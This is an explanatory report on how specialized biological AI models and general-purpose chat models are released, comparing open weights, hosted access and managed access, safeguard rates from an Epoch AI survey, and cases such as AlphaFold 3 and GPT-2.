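# Release Norms for Specialized Scientific AI Models and General-Purpose Chat Models

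## What are specialized scientific models, and what does it mean to release one?

A specialized scientific model is an AI model that learns mainly from scientific data, such as protein sequences, genomes or molecules, and handles a limited range of tasks. A biologist might use one to predict the shape of a protein, or to estimate which genetic variants contribute to a disease. A chat model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a general-purpose language model that answers requests in ordinary language. Both kinds can speed up research in biology and chemistry, and both are dual use, meaning that people can use them for harm as well as good.

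Developers release specialized scientific models and general-purpose chat models in different ways. University groups, which build most scientific models, often put them on the internet for anyone to download. The companies behind the leading chat models mostly keep them on their own servers. Before release, these companies also run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, mainly whether it could help someone cause harm. To compare these practices, it helps to know what scientific models do and which parts of a model a developer can release.

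### Proteins, genomes and molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Structure-prediction models take the sequence of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and predict the folded shape. The most famous is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Design models do the reverse. The user specifies a shape or a function, such as binding to a particular site on another protein, and the model proposes sequences that might work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a harmless case in which a model called ESM3 produced a working green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a glowing label inside cells. Its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

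Genomic models take DNA as input. AlphaGenome, another DeepMind model, accepts up to a million DNA letters and predicts how a cell will use them, including how active its genes will be (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). A researcher who has found a one-letter variant can run the sequence with and without it and compare the predictions for a first indication of whether the variant disturbs a gene. Other genomic models also write DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, built with several partners, can continue a sequence when given its start. It was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

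Chemistry models deal mostly with small molecules, the kind that make up most medicines. Some take a molecule's structure and predict a property, such as how well it dissolves or how toxic it is. Others take a target protein and propose molecules that should bind to it. A drug team with several hundred candidates might use a property-predicting model to drop the ones that look toxic before spending money on making them.

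*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including the leading chat models. Around half are for protein engineering or small-molecule design. Developers made about one in five by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on additional data. The most common starting point was ESM-2, a protein model that other groups used to build 58 of the models.

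Design models produce proposals, many of which fail. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* anniversary post of March 2026 describes a project to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat resistant infections. Of 285 designs the team tested, 16 worked. Testing a biological design usually means ordering synthetic DNA, so many biosecurity proposals involve synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers check what customers are ordering and who they are.

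The distinction between scientific and chat models holds for most models, but not all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counts the more adaptable biological models as general-purpose AI because users can apply them to many tasks within their field. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a chat model, has designed protein binders that worked in experiments.

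### How they differ from chat models

Universities produce the great majority of the models in Epoch AI's survey, followed by research institutes and corporations. The academic share of all such models is probably smaller, because Epoch AI had information on organizations for only about 72% of the models and has little information on those that drug companies build for their own use. Corporations are more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, partly because that group includes the leading chat models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) points out that a regulator can easily identify the few firms able to train a leading chat model, whereas design tools come from academic and start-up laboratories in many countries.

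Most scientific models are also small. Developers measure size in parameters, which are mostly weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. By Epoch AI's count, most biological models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion. According to Moulange and colleagues, training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model with 130 million parameters, took four weeks on eight graphics chips, which would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. They compare this with GPT-4, then the most capable chat model, which reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters and cost $63 million to train. Leading chat models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. RoseTTAFold is a cheap example, since the largest biological training runs cost millions of dollars, though even these use only about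 a hundredth of the computing that goes into a leading chat model. A university department could afford to train a typical scientific model, but not a leading chat model.

The inputs and outputs differ just as much. A person using a chat model types a question and reads an answer. Evo 2 takes a string of the letters A, C, G and T and returns more letters, or a score for how probable the string is. AlphaGenome returns thousands of rows of numbers. To use either model, a person has to know which sequence to submit and how to interpret the result, and then usually needs a laboratory to check it. Developers are now adding chat interfaces to some of these tools and connecting them to agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by running other software. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use.

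A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce misuse of a model. The most familiar safeguard for chat models is training them to refuse dangerous requests, usually backed by input and output filters. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* documents that the quality of safeguards varies greatly between chat models. When refusal works, it is because a request in words often reveals what the person wants. A DNA sequence doesn't reveal this, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker could submit the same one.

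Chan and colleagues conclude that the methods for making chat models refuse "transfer poorly" to biological models. Developers then have to rely on other measures, such as screening outputs, controlling access, or data exclusion, which means leaving selected data (the genomes of certain viruses, say) out of the training set. The conclusion may be slightly too strong, because Bengio and colleagues list training models to refuse queries about pathogenic viruses among the existing safeguards, and a developer who runs a model as an online service can filter requests before they reach it. With a pure sequence model, however, any such refusal can depend only on the sequence, not on why someone is asking.

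### What a developer can release

A finished model has several parts, and a developer can publish some of them and keep the rest.

| Part | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | Learn how the method works, judge the reported results, and try to rebuild the model from the description |
| Code | Inspect the design; run the model, given the weights; train a new copy, given the data |
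| Training data | Study what the model learned from; with the training code and enough computing power, produce an equivalent model |
| Weights | With the code to run them, use the whole model on one's own machines, fine-tune it and pass on copies |
| Hosted access | Send inputs and receive outputs through a website or programming interface while the developer keeps the weights |

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its training code and data are public. Because weights alone are just a large file of numbers, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Among life scientists, "fully open source" usually means that the code, data and weights are all public. Evo 2 meets that standard,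 but most chat models called open source do not, because their developers release the weights without the training code and data.

The parts of a release can partly substitute for one another. Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a technically competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can produce a model of equivalent performance. So withholding the weights is a real restriction only if training is expensive or some of the data stay private. If the developer of a model like RoseTTAFold publishes the code and data but keeps the weights, such a user can train an equivalent model for about $10,000 worth of computing. For the largest models, withholding the weights excludes nearly everyone because so few can afford the training.

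Licences can also restrict how people use a released model. The AlphaGenome page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers the code under a permissive open-source licence and the weights for non-commercial use only. Users must log in and accept the terms, and the site processes requests immediately. Such terms restrain people who intend to follow them, but they do not physically prevent a recipient from breaking them.

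Developers often mix these options. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through DeepMind's hosted service, while users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through a programming interface and publishes a smaller version for academic research. Carter and Butchello call this managed access, in which the developer decides how much of a model to give users based on the model's risk and what the developer has verified about them. In these commercial cases, developers often also want to protect a product. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites an interviewee who sees more and more companies selling biological design through web pages and interfaces while keeping the weights and data private.

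### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cut off an abusive account, fix a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The new holder can fine-tune the copy, remove its safeguards and give it to others, and the developer may never find out.

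Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders casual misusers, but this doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. The Arc Institute reported more than 100,000 downloads of the Evo 2 models from Hugging Face in roughly their first year, along with 88,000 from the code-sharing site GitHub. Those figures count downloads rather than people, and automated systems probably account for many of them, but even a small fraction would be far too many copies to track down. Models built from the original would also remain. If the developers of ESM-2 withdrew it, the 58 models that other groups have built from it would still exist.

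A host can also fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which users may not switch to. A developer who starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, after a year of watching how people use the model, but a developer who has published the weights can't take them back. This is a reason for caution with a model whose abilities nobody has measured, but a much weaker one for the many scientific models that could do little harm in anyone's hands.

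### Openness and usability

Carter and Butchello argue that a model's "openness" and its "accessibility" are different things, and Evo 2 is an example. According to Evo 2's GitHub page, the 40-billion-parameter version needs several H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, as well as a Linux system and a chain of specialist software. A 7-billion-parameter version runs on more ordinary hardware, but someone still has to set it up. The chip maker Nvidia hosts the larger version, which people can use there without installing anything. For a biologist at a small college with no computing staff, the hosted service is more accessible, even though it gives her less of the model.

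A hosted service opens a model to people who could never have run the weights themselves, some of whom may mean harm, but it also gives the host a chance to notice them. The weights are most valuable to people with the skill and equipment to run and modify them. Most of those people are legitimate scientists, who need the full model to check published results or adapt it to a new problem. A skilled attacker would also want the weights, to avoid being monitored by the host.

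### Two kinds of concern

The usual way of dividing the risks goes back to Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Sandbrink argued that chat models may give more people access to existing knowledge and abilities, because they gather scattered information, explain it to non-experts and help when an experiment goes wrong. Biological design tools, his term for models that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents, could instead let experts make things that nobody could make before.

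Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative and did not treat the division as fixed. Design tools could also lower barriers if their designs became reliable enough for users to skip laboratory testing, and chat models could let more people use design tools. A roundtable of more than 50 experts in June 2025 largely kept his scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarizes the discussion, also records doubts about how well anyone can measure uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with a model than with other resources alone. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and rarely write down, so a plausible answer from a model may not lead to a working experiment.

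If the division is roughly right, the two kinds of model need different release policies. The worry about chat models is that a very large number of people with little expertise use them, but refusals and account monitoring can stop many of these users. Design tools raise concern about a small number of capable people who can easily install software. For that group, the most important factor is whether the weights are available at all.

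## How openly are scientific and chat models released today?

Most scientific models come without downloadable weights, despite their reputation for openness. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024 and found public weights for about 23%. More of the models came with the code needed to run them (58%), their training data (46%) or their training code (28%). Only 3.8% were available solely through an API.

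These shares overlap, but at most 23% of the surveyed models can be fully open source in the life scientists' sense, with code, data and weights all public.

Missing weights matter less for scientific models than for chat models, because a university laboratory can often retrain a small scientific model from its public code and data. A developer may also have left the weights out without meaning to restrict access.

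### How Epoch AI counted

Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, commissioned the survey. Epoch AI's team searched two indexes of academic papers and a chemistry preprint server, and got about 34,000 results. GPT-5-mini screened the titles and abstracts, and AI then screened the full text of the remaining papers. Gemini 3.0 Flash extracted each model's name, size, training data, safeguards and availability. Staff reviewed every field for the 72 notable models. The other 1,124 entries rely on AI annotation, though staff also checked every one that reported a safeguard.

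That check catches safeguards that Gemini recorded by mistake, but not ones it missed, so the safeguard count is more likely to be too low than too high. The availability figures had no such check outside the notable models. Epoch AI instructed Gemini to record a release only where it could quote the paper as evidence. A developer who posted the weights a month after publication could therefore be counted as not releasing them, and one who promised to post them but never did could be counted as releasing them. The true share of models with public weights could be noticeably higher or lower than 23%.

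Epoch AI could not automatically retrieve 643 of the papers for its survey. It downloaded 478 of those by hand and left out the other 165, which it would have had to buy individually. The survey's bigger gap is models that nobody has described in a paper, including much of what drug companies build for themselves. It measures only the openness of published models, whose developers have already decided to share something.

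The percentages also weight obscure and famous models equally. A scientist who wants to design a protein needs only one good tool, and so does someone who intends harm. For both, the overall percentages matter less than whether the best models for the task are open.

### Safeguards and risk assessments

Scientific and chat models differ most in their safeguards. Epoch AI found at least one documented safeguard for 95% of frontier language models (the most advanced chat models), but for 1.4% of the other models. It counted only concrete measures, so a statement in a paper that the benefits outweigh the risks did not qualify.

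These percentages represent small numbers of models. Across the whole survey, about 38 of 1,196 models (3.2%) have a safeguard, and more than half of those are language models. Epoch AI gives only percentages for the two groups, but the counts below fit its rounded figures.

| | Frontier language models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 22 | 1,174 |
| Any documented safeguard | 21 | 17 |
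| Risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | 19 | 9 |

Percentages for the biology models with safeguards are therefore based on 17 models. Epoch AI reports that 65% of them use safety techniques applied after training, 35% use filtered training data and 6% filter inputs or outputs during use. These percentages correspond to eleven, six and one models. Reclassifying one model would change any of these figures by about six percentage points.

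The labels are also hard to tell apart. Epoch AI's instructions to Gemini counted output classifiers and screening of user requests as "post-training safety techniques", though both sound a lot like filtering during use. The figures can't support a firm claim about which safeguards biologists prefer.

The gap between the two groups is too large for these problems to explain away, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. It sets about 22 frontier language models against biology models of every size, from major protein models to small tools from a single laboratory. The notable biology models would be a closer match. About 25 of the 72 notable models of all kinds have safeguards. If that group includes all 22 frontier language models, which seems likely, then about 4 of the other 50 have safeguards, or 8%. That is several times the rate among less prominent biology models but far below the 95%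 among frontier language models.

An earlier edition of the database gave similar results. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reported in 2025 that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards, and that the most capable models tended to have more. That edition favoured prominent models, while the new one includes many minor ones, so comparing them can't show whether safeguards have become more common.

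Epoch AI distinguishes formal risk assessments, such as consulting biosecurity experts before deciding on release, from tests of whether a model can perform a dangerous task. The developers of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reported doing both. Scientific models generally have neither, though Evo 2 is one of the few exceptions.

Test results can change the terms on which companies release chat models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

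Many of the models in the survey may need no safeguards, so it is unclear how worrying the 1.4% figure is. A model that predicts how well a drug candidate dissolves, for example, has little to refuse, and a formal risk assessment of it would be mostly wasted effort. The share of risky models with safeguards would be more useful, but someone would have to decide which models are risky. Epoch AI borrowed its categories from a project that attempts this, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, but its headline percentages cover models of every risk level. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards work, so the 95% figure for chat models reflects developers' efforts rather than how safe the models are.

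### The data that Epoch AI withholds

Anyone can download Epoch AI's database, but the public version omits its information on safeguards. Researchers and others with a legitimate interest can request it by email. Villalobos and Atanasov wrote in 2025 that the same arrangement was meant to protect sensitive information while still allowing responsible research. A public list of capable models without safeguards would make those models easier to find.

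This is also a release decision, a form of managed access for a dataset. The drawback is that readers of the public version can't check which 17 biology models have safeguards, or whether the models that most need them are among the 17. The protection is also only partial, since Epoch AI took most of the information from papers that other people can read. Still, assembling the list again would take real work, and a serious researcher only has to send an email to request it.

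### Scientific models, from open to closed

OpenFold3 is about as open as a model can be. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, DNA and other proteins. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit group of academic and industry partners, published the model's training data and weights, the code for training and running it, and the evaluation scripts, all under permissive licences. Other groups can therefore retrain the model and check the reported results. The consortium reports performance competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the tasks it evaluated.

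Boltz-2, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also predicts how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model* says the code, weights and training data will be available under a permissive licence. In January 2026 the developers founded a company, also called Boltz, which let them raise venture capital while keeping these models open, according to Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models*. NTI reports that the company has also agreed to train models on private data from the drug maker Pfizer. The same developers can therefore produce both open and closed models.

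RFdiffusion3 designs new proteins rather than predicting the behaviour of existing ones, so Sandbrink's concern about experts making things nobody could make before applies to it more directly. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released the weights and training code in December 2025. The institute's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) presents the training code as the more significant part of the release, because scientists can use it to add new data and adapt the model to new problems.

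The institute has continued to release its models openly as they have improved. In October 2026 it introduced RFD4-Proteina, built with Nvidia, and released it the same day under a permissive open-source licence. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports that the model's design success rates on computational benchmarks are five to ten times those of earlier models.

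Biohub, a nonprofit research organization, has made the ESM family of models more open. It acquired EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the partly restricted ESM3, and in May 2026 it made two newer models, ESMC and ESMFold2, freely available (Biohub, 2026). Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026) describes ESMFold2 as fully open source, with no restrictions on commercial use.

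DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (2024) reports laboratory results but offers no download. The company cited biosecurity as a reason for what it called "our phased approach to sharing this work" and said it was consulting outside experts. Researchers at the Francis Crick Institute in London tested some of the designs without having the model. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Is Preparing For AI's Biggest Risk* reported that Google was expanding access to selected AI tools for governments and researchers.

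The effect of restricting AlphaProteo depends on what else people can download. In 2024 its proteins bound about ten times more strongly, on average, than those from the best existing methods, so DeepMind was withholding an advantage. That advantage has probably shrunk. Biohub reports that between 36% and 88% of the compact binders it designed with ESMFold2 worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. These results show that a capable user no longer needs AlphaProteo to design working binders, though they don't show which model is better, because the two organizations tested mostly different targets. DeepMind may also have had commercial reasons for caution, since it was exploring drug design with AlphaProteo at its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

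Two drug-discovery companies, Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, give outsiders no access to their latest models, according to NTI. NTI thinks this may prevent some misuse but also makes the models harder to govern, because outsiders know less about what the models can do. It expects the divide between open and private models to widen as performance comes to depend more on private data. Isomorphic Labs, for example, attributes part of the improvement in its latest system, IsoDDE, to data it has not published.

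### Chat models, from open to closed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of the best-known chat models private, but almost anyone can use Claude, GPT or Gemini online. A few models are available to far fewer people. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery, through a programme for trusted users whose early partners included Amgen and Moderna. That month, Anthropic also limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking abilities. NTI mentions reports of unauthorized access within days, so keeping the weights private does not by itself stop outsiders from using a model.

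Many other chat models are open-weight. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have published the weights of some of the strongest, and Google offers the open-weight Gemma family alongside Gemini. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* puts open models about four months behind the frontier. If that is right, people can download a model of similar general ability about four months after a company releases a new hosted model with careful safeguards. The lag in biology could be different.

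The Chinese companies may not keep releasing their models openly. In spring 2026, NTI saw signs that Alibaba was turning to closed releases to make more money. If other developers do the same, the supply of new open-weight chat models could shrink for reasons unrelated to biosecurity, though the models already published would remain in circulation.

Lining up the examples by what outsiders can get shows how far the two fields overlap:

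| What outsiders can get | Scientific models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Code, training data and weights | OpenFold3, Boltz-2 | Rare among leading models |
| Weights, but not everything used in training | AlphaFold 3, for non-commercial users | DeepSeek's models, Gemma |
| Hosted access for the public | Design services that companies sell online | Claude, GPT, Gemini |
| Access or collaboration for selected partners | AlphaProteo | GPT-Rosalind |
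| No access | Latest models from Isomorphic Labs and Nabla | Models that companies use only internally |

The most famous chat models are generally closed and many academic scientific tools are open, but a model's category is a poor guide to how openly that particular model was released. Developers in Epoch AI's survey shared their data twice as often as their weights, the reverse of the usual practice with open-weight chat models.

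## Why do scientists usually publish their models in full?

Academic biologists still treat publishing a model's code, data and weights as the standard, though only a minority of biological models meet it. They object loudly when a famous paper falls short. The standard comes from databases, journal rules and habits of academic credit that predate concerns about the misuse of protein models.

### Public data and blind tests

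In 1971 biologists set up the Protein Data Bank, a free archive for protein structures found in the laboratory. GenBank, a similar archive for DNA sequences, followed in 1982, according to slides on scientific publishing from the American Ceramic Society (2011). Most journals now expect authors to deposit a new protein structure when they publish it. According to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024), finding one structure by experiment can take about as long as a PhD and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Scientists who deposit a structure are giving away a lot of work, but they can use everyone else's structures for free.

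Structure-prediction models depend on this archive. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on structures released up to September 2021 and tested it on 8,856 released later, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) cites protein folding as an AI breakthrough that depended on high-quality data. Many biologists feel that a developer who benefits this much from other people's deposits owes the field something in return.

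The field also tests models in a shared contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organizers have collected protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public, so no competitor can have trained on them. The organizers give competitors only the amino-acid sequences and compare the predictions with the real structures. AlphaFold 2's wide margin of victory in 2020 persuaded most biologists that it worked, months before DeepMind released any code.

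CASP therefore lets a developer prove a claim without releasing the model, but only for the proteins in that year's contest. For everything else, researchers compare models by running them. AlphaFold 3's developers ran an open-source rival, RoseTTAFold2NA, on their own test set and downloaded other teams' entries from the CASP website. When their paper came out, those teams could not run AlphaFold 3 in the same way.

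### What journals and funders require

In 2003 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described publishing as a "quid pro quo" in which authors get credit in exchange for disclosing their findings. Authors have to share their work in a form that others can both verify and build on. The Academies applied this equally to companies and universities.

The duty to let others verify a result and the duty to let them build on it require different kinds of access to an AI model. To verify a prediction, another scientist needs to run the model on new examples, which a hosted service without tight limits would allow. To build on the model, she usually needs the code and the weights. A restricted release can therefore satisfy the first duty fairly well but will often fail the second.

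Journals have turned the principle into rules, with exceptions. *Science* requires authors to put all data and code in the paper or in a permanent public repository, except in cases of "security concerns" or personal privacy, according to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025). *PLOS Biology* has required authors to publish the code behind their results since January 2026. Its *Code Availability* lists "dual use concerns of the code" among the acceptable reasons for restricting access, along with legal and ethical ones. An author with an exemption should ideally deposit the code in a repository with controlled access. If that isn't possible, someone other than the authors, such as an institutional committee, has to handle requests for access. The editors may still reject a paper whose central code "cannot be shared".

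Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, words its general rule more softly. *Our Code Policy* says "we strongly encourage" authors to publish new code, but allows that this is sometimes impossible, such as when sharing would expose research participants' private data. It also says that submitting a paper "implies that all relevant new code will be made freely available" to any researcher. The *Nature* journals require authors to submit code for peer review.

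Funders have rules of their own:

- The US National Institutes of Health asks applicants whether they will share the data behind their papers by the time of publication. Applicants who want limits get up to 300 words to give ethical, legal or technical reasons (NIH (2026)).
- Wellcome, a British charity, also expects grant holders to share any original software that others need to replicate an analysis, as Wellcome Open Research (2022) explains. Wellcome allows delays or restrictions to protect intellectual property.
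- The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, covers data and software that are integral to a publication. HHMI makes an exception for material that other scientists can readily get from a third party on reasonable terms.

A scientist with a worrying model could plausibly use several of these exceptions. It is less clear how strictly anyone enforces the rules in ordinary cases. *Science* hired a company called DataSeer to check 2,680 of its papers from 2021 to 2024. Of the papers that generated code, 41% shared it, compared with 29% at the PLOS journals and 8% at the publisher Taylor and Francis. These figures may slightly understate sharing, because DataSeer counted a paper as generating code if it named a programming tool, and some of those authors may have had little to share.

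Firm rules seem to work better. Under its *Code Availability* policy, PLOS Computational Biology has required code sharing for papers submitted since 30 March 2021, and it asks peer reviewers to check compliance. PLOS found that authors shared their code for 87% of the papers submitted under the rule. Nearly all of that journal's authors write code for a living, so a general biology journal might not do as well.

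Neither Springer Nature's policy nor that of *PLOS Biology* mentions model weights. *PLOS Biology* lists "new computational models" among the things authors must share, which an editor could read as either including or excluding weights. This omission may partly explain why developers in Epoch AI's survey released code and training data much more often than weights, since an academic who posts the code and data has probably done everything the journal asked for.

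### AlphaFold 3 and the argument with *Nature*

DeepMind followed the custom with AlphaFold 2. It published the method in *Nature* in July 2021 along with code and weights, and put predicted structures for about 200 million proteins in a free database. Other groups then adapted the code for protein design and for predicting how proteins assemble.

When DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, they released neither the code nor the weights. They described the algorithms in pseudocode, an outline that a programmer can read but a computer can't run. Scientists could use the model only for non-commercial work, through a free website that initially allowed ten predictions a day. *AlphaFold3 Validation and the Role of Journals* (Fraser, 2024) reports that the site also accepted only about 20 small molecules and ions, all of them natural. So nobody outside the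 two companies could test the *Nature* paper's most exciting claim, that the model could predict how proteins bind to new drug-like molecules.

Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said there were "emails flying" between researchers within an hour (GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*). Roland Dunbrack, a peer reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper, had repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. On 14 May he, Wankowicz and eight colleagues sent *Nature* a letter of protest that more than 1,050 scientists eventually endorsed. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) complained that the journal had not enforced its own written policies. They estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and doubted that anyone could fully validate the results even then.

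*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision. She said that editors consider many factors when code is unavailable, "including the potential implications for biosecurity", and that pseudocode was one way to support reproducibility in such cases (Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024)). About a week after the letter, the journal wrote in an unsigned editorial that its editors would evaluate any reason for withholding code and might decline a paper if important code was missing. Wankowicz and colleagues replied that this let *Nature* vary its standards from one organization to the next without telling readers why.

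DeepMind changed its position before *Nature* did. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, members of the AlphaFold 3 team promised on X to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They published the code on 11 November 2024. To get the weights, academics had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, as Goddard noted in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). Researchers could then run the model on possible drugs, which the website had not allowed.

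On 27 November 2024, *Nature* recorded the release of AlphaFold 3's "inference code", the code for running the finished model, in an *Addendum* by Abramson, Adler and colleagues. DeepMind did not release the training code, so other groups could check AlphaFold 3 but could not retrain it from DeepMind's own software.

Some had already started to build their own. Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery released similar models in the late summer of 2024, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2, in November. An early version of OpenFold3 followed in October 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* presents it as part of the same push for transparency. The letter was about right that rebuilding the model would take months, at least for groups with plenty of computing power. If a developer publishes a detailed method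 and the training data are public, withholding the code to limit misuse only causes a short delay.

### Commercial and biosecurity reasons

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding the code. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company wanted scientists to have access without compromising "Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The website's limits fit this explanation well, since it accepted proteins, DNA and RNA but not new drug-like molecules, which are Isomorphic's business.

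Biosecurity came into the argument mainly through Skipper. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. Google did report consulting more than 50 experts, as well as specialist outside organizations, across biosecurity, research and industry about the AlphaFold models' capabilities and risks. It did not say in its announcement what they had advised, or connect their advice to the missing code.

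The consultation may well have influenced the release. A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, and an application form leaves a record of who has the weights. But the form also keeps out competing drug companies, so the motive can't be inferred from the terms of release. The timing is better evidence, because if biosecurity had been the main obstacle, a protest probably wouldn't have removed it within days. DeepMind did cite biosecurity when it withheld AlphaProteo.

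A company that wants to protect its revenue would restrict different models than one worried about biosecurity. It will withhold its most valuable model even if that model is harmless, and may give away a risky one that has no market. A company's decision to keep a model closed is therefore weak evidence that it thought the model was dangerous.

### Isomorphic's private engine

Isomorphic Labs has since become more secretive. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, its drug-design engine, in a 27-page technical report that described the results but very little of the method. The company says IsoDDE predicts a drug candidate's binding strength more accurately than Boltz-2 or the slow physics-based calculations chemists usually rely on. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who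 works on open versions of AlphaFold, called it a major advance. He was most impressed by its predictions for molecules very unlike those in its training data, but added, "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details."

Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal them. Its deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis could be worth billions of pounds, so it has an obvious business reason to keep them secret.

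In a 2024 letter, Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that the amount of disclosure in the AlphaFold 3 paper was appropriate for "an announcement on a company website", but not for a journal. Isomorphic later announced IsoDDE on its own website rather than in a journal. This broke no journal's rules, but scientists have learned much less from it than from AlphaFold 3, whose pseudocode gave other groups something to work from. Fraser, who also signed the letter, had dismissed the idea that companies will stop publishing if journals hold them to the same rules as everyone else. IsoDDE gives that idea some support, though Isomorphic might have kept its method private whatever the journals did.

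Open developers may also no longer be able to catch up. Everyone can train on the Protein Data Bank, so until recently the open and closed groups had much the same data and competed on methods and computing power. But drug companies also hold many structures of proteins bound to their own drug candidates that they have never deposited there. Open developers can often work out a rival's method, as they did with AlphaFold 3, but they can't recreate data they have never seen. IsoDDE supports NTI's forecast of a widening gap only if its improvement came from private structures.

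Specialists disagree about whether that is what happened. Jaderberg credits a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to other companies' private structures, and that outsiders don't know how much the extra data helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that the private structures were essential, because his own team is still getting large improvements from public data. Comparing versions of IsoDDE trained with and without the private data would test this, but only Isomorphic can do that. Corso has an interest in open models succeeding, as Isomorphic does in seeming hard to copy. If Corso is right, an open model should match IsoDDE's published results before long.

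### How chat models moved behind hosted services

Chat models started out closer to the academic custom. AI researchers in the 2010s commonly published their papers and code, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 with the weights. It departed from this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing English. OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters.

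OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics complained that outsiders couldn't check the work, much as the biologists would in 2024, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already trained their own version of the full model and put it online in August. As with AlphaFold 3, a published method and affordable training made the restriction temporary.

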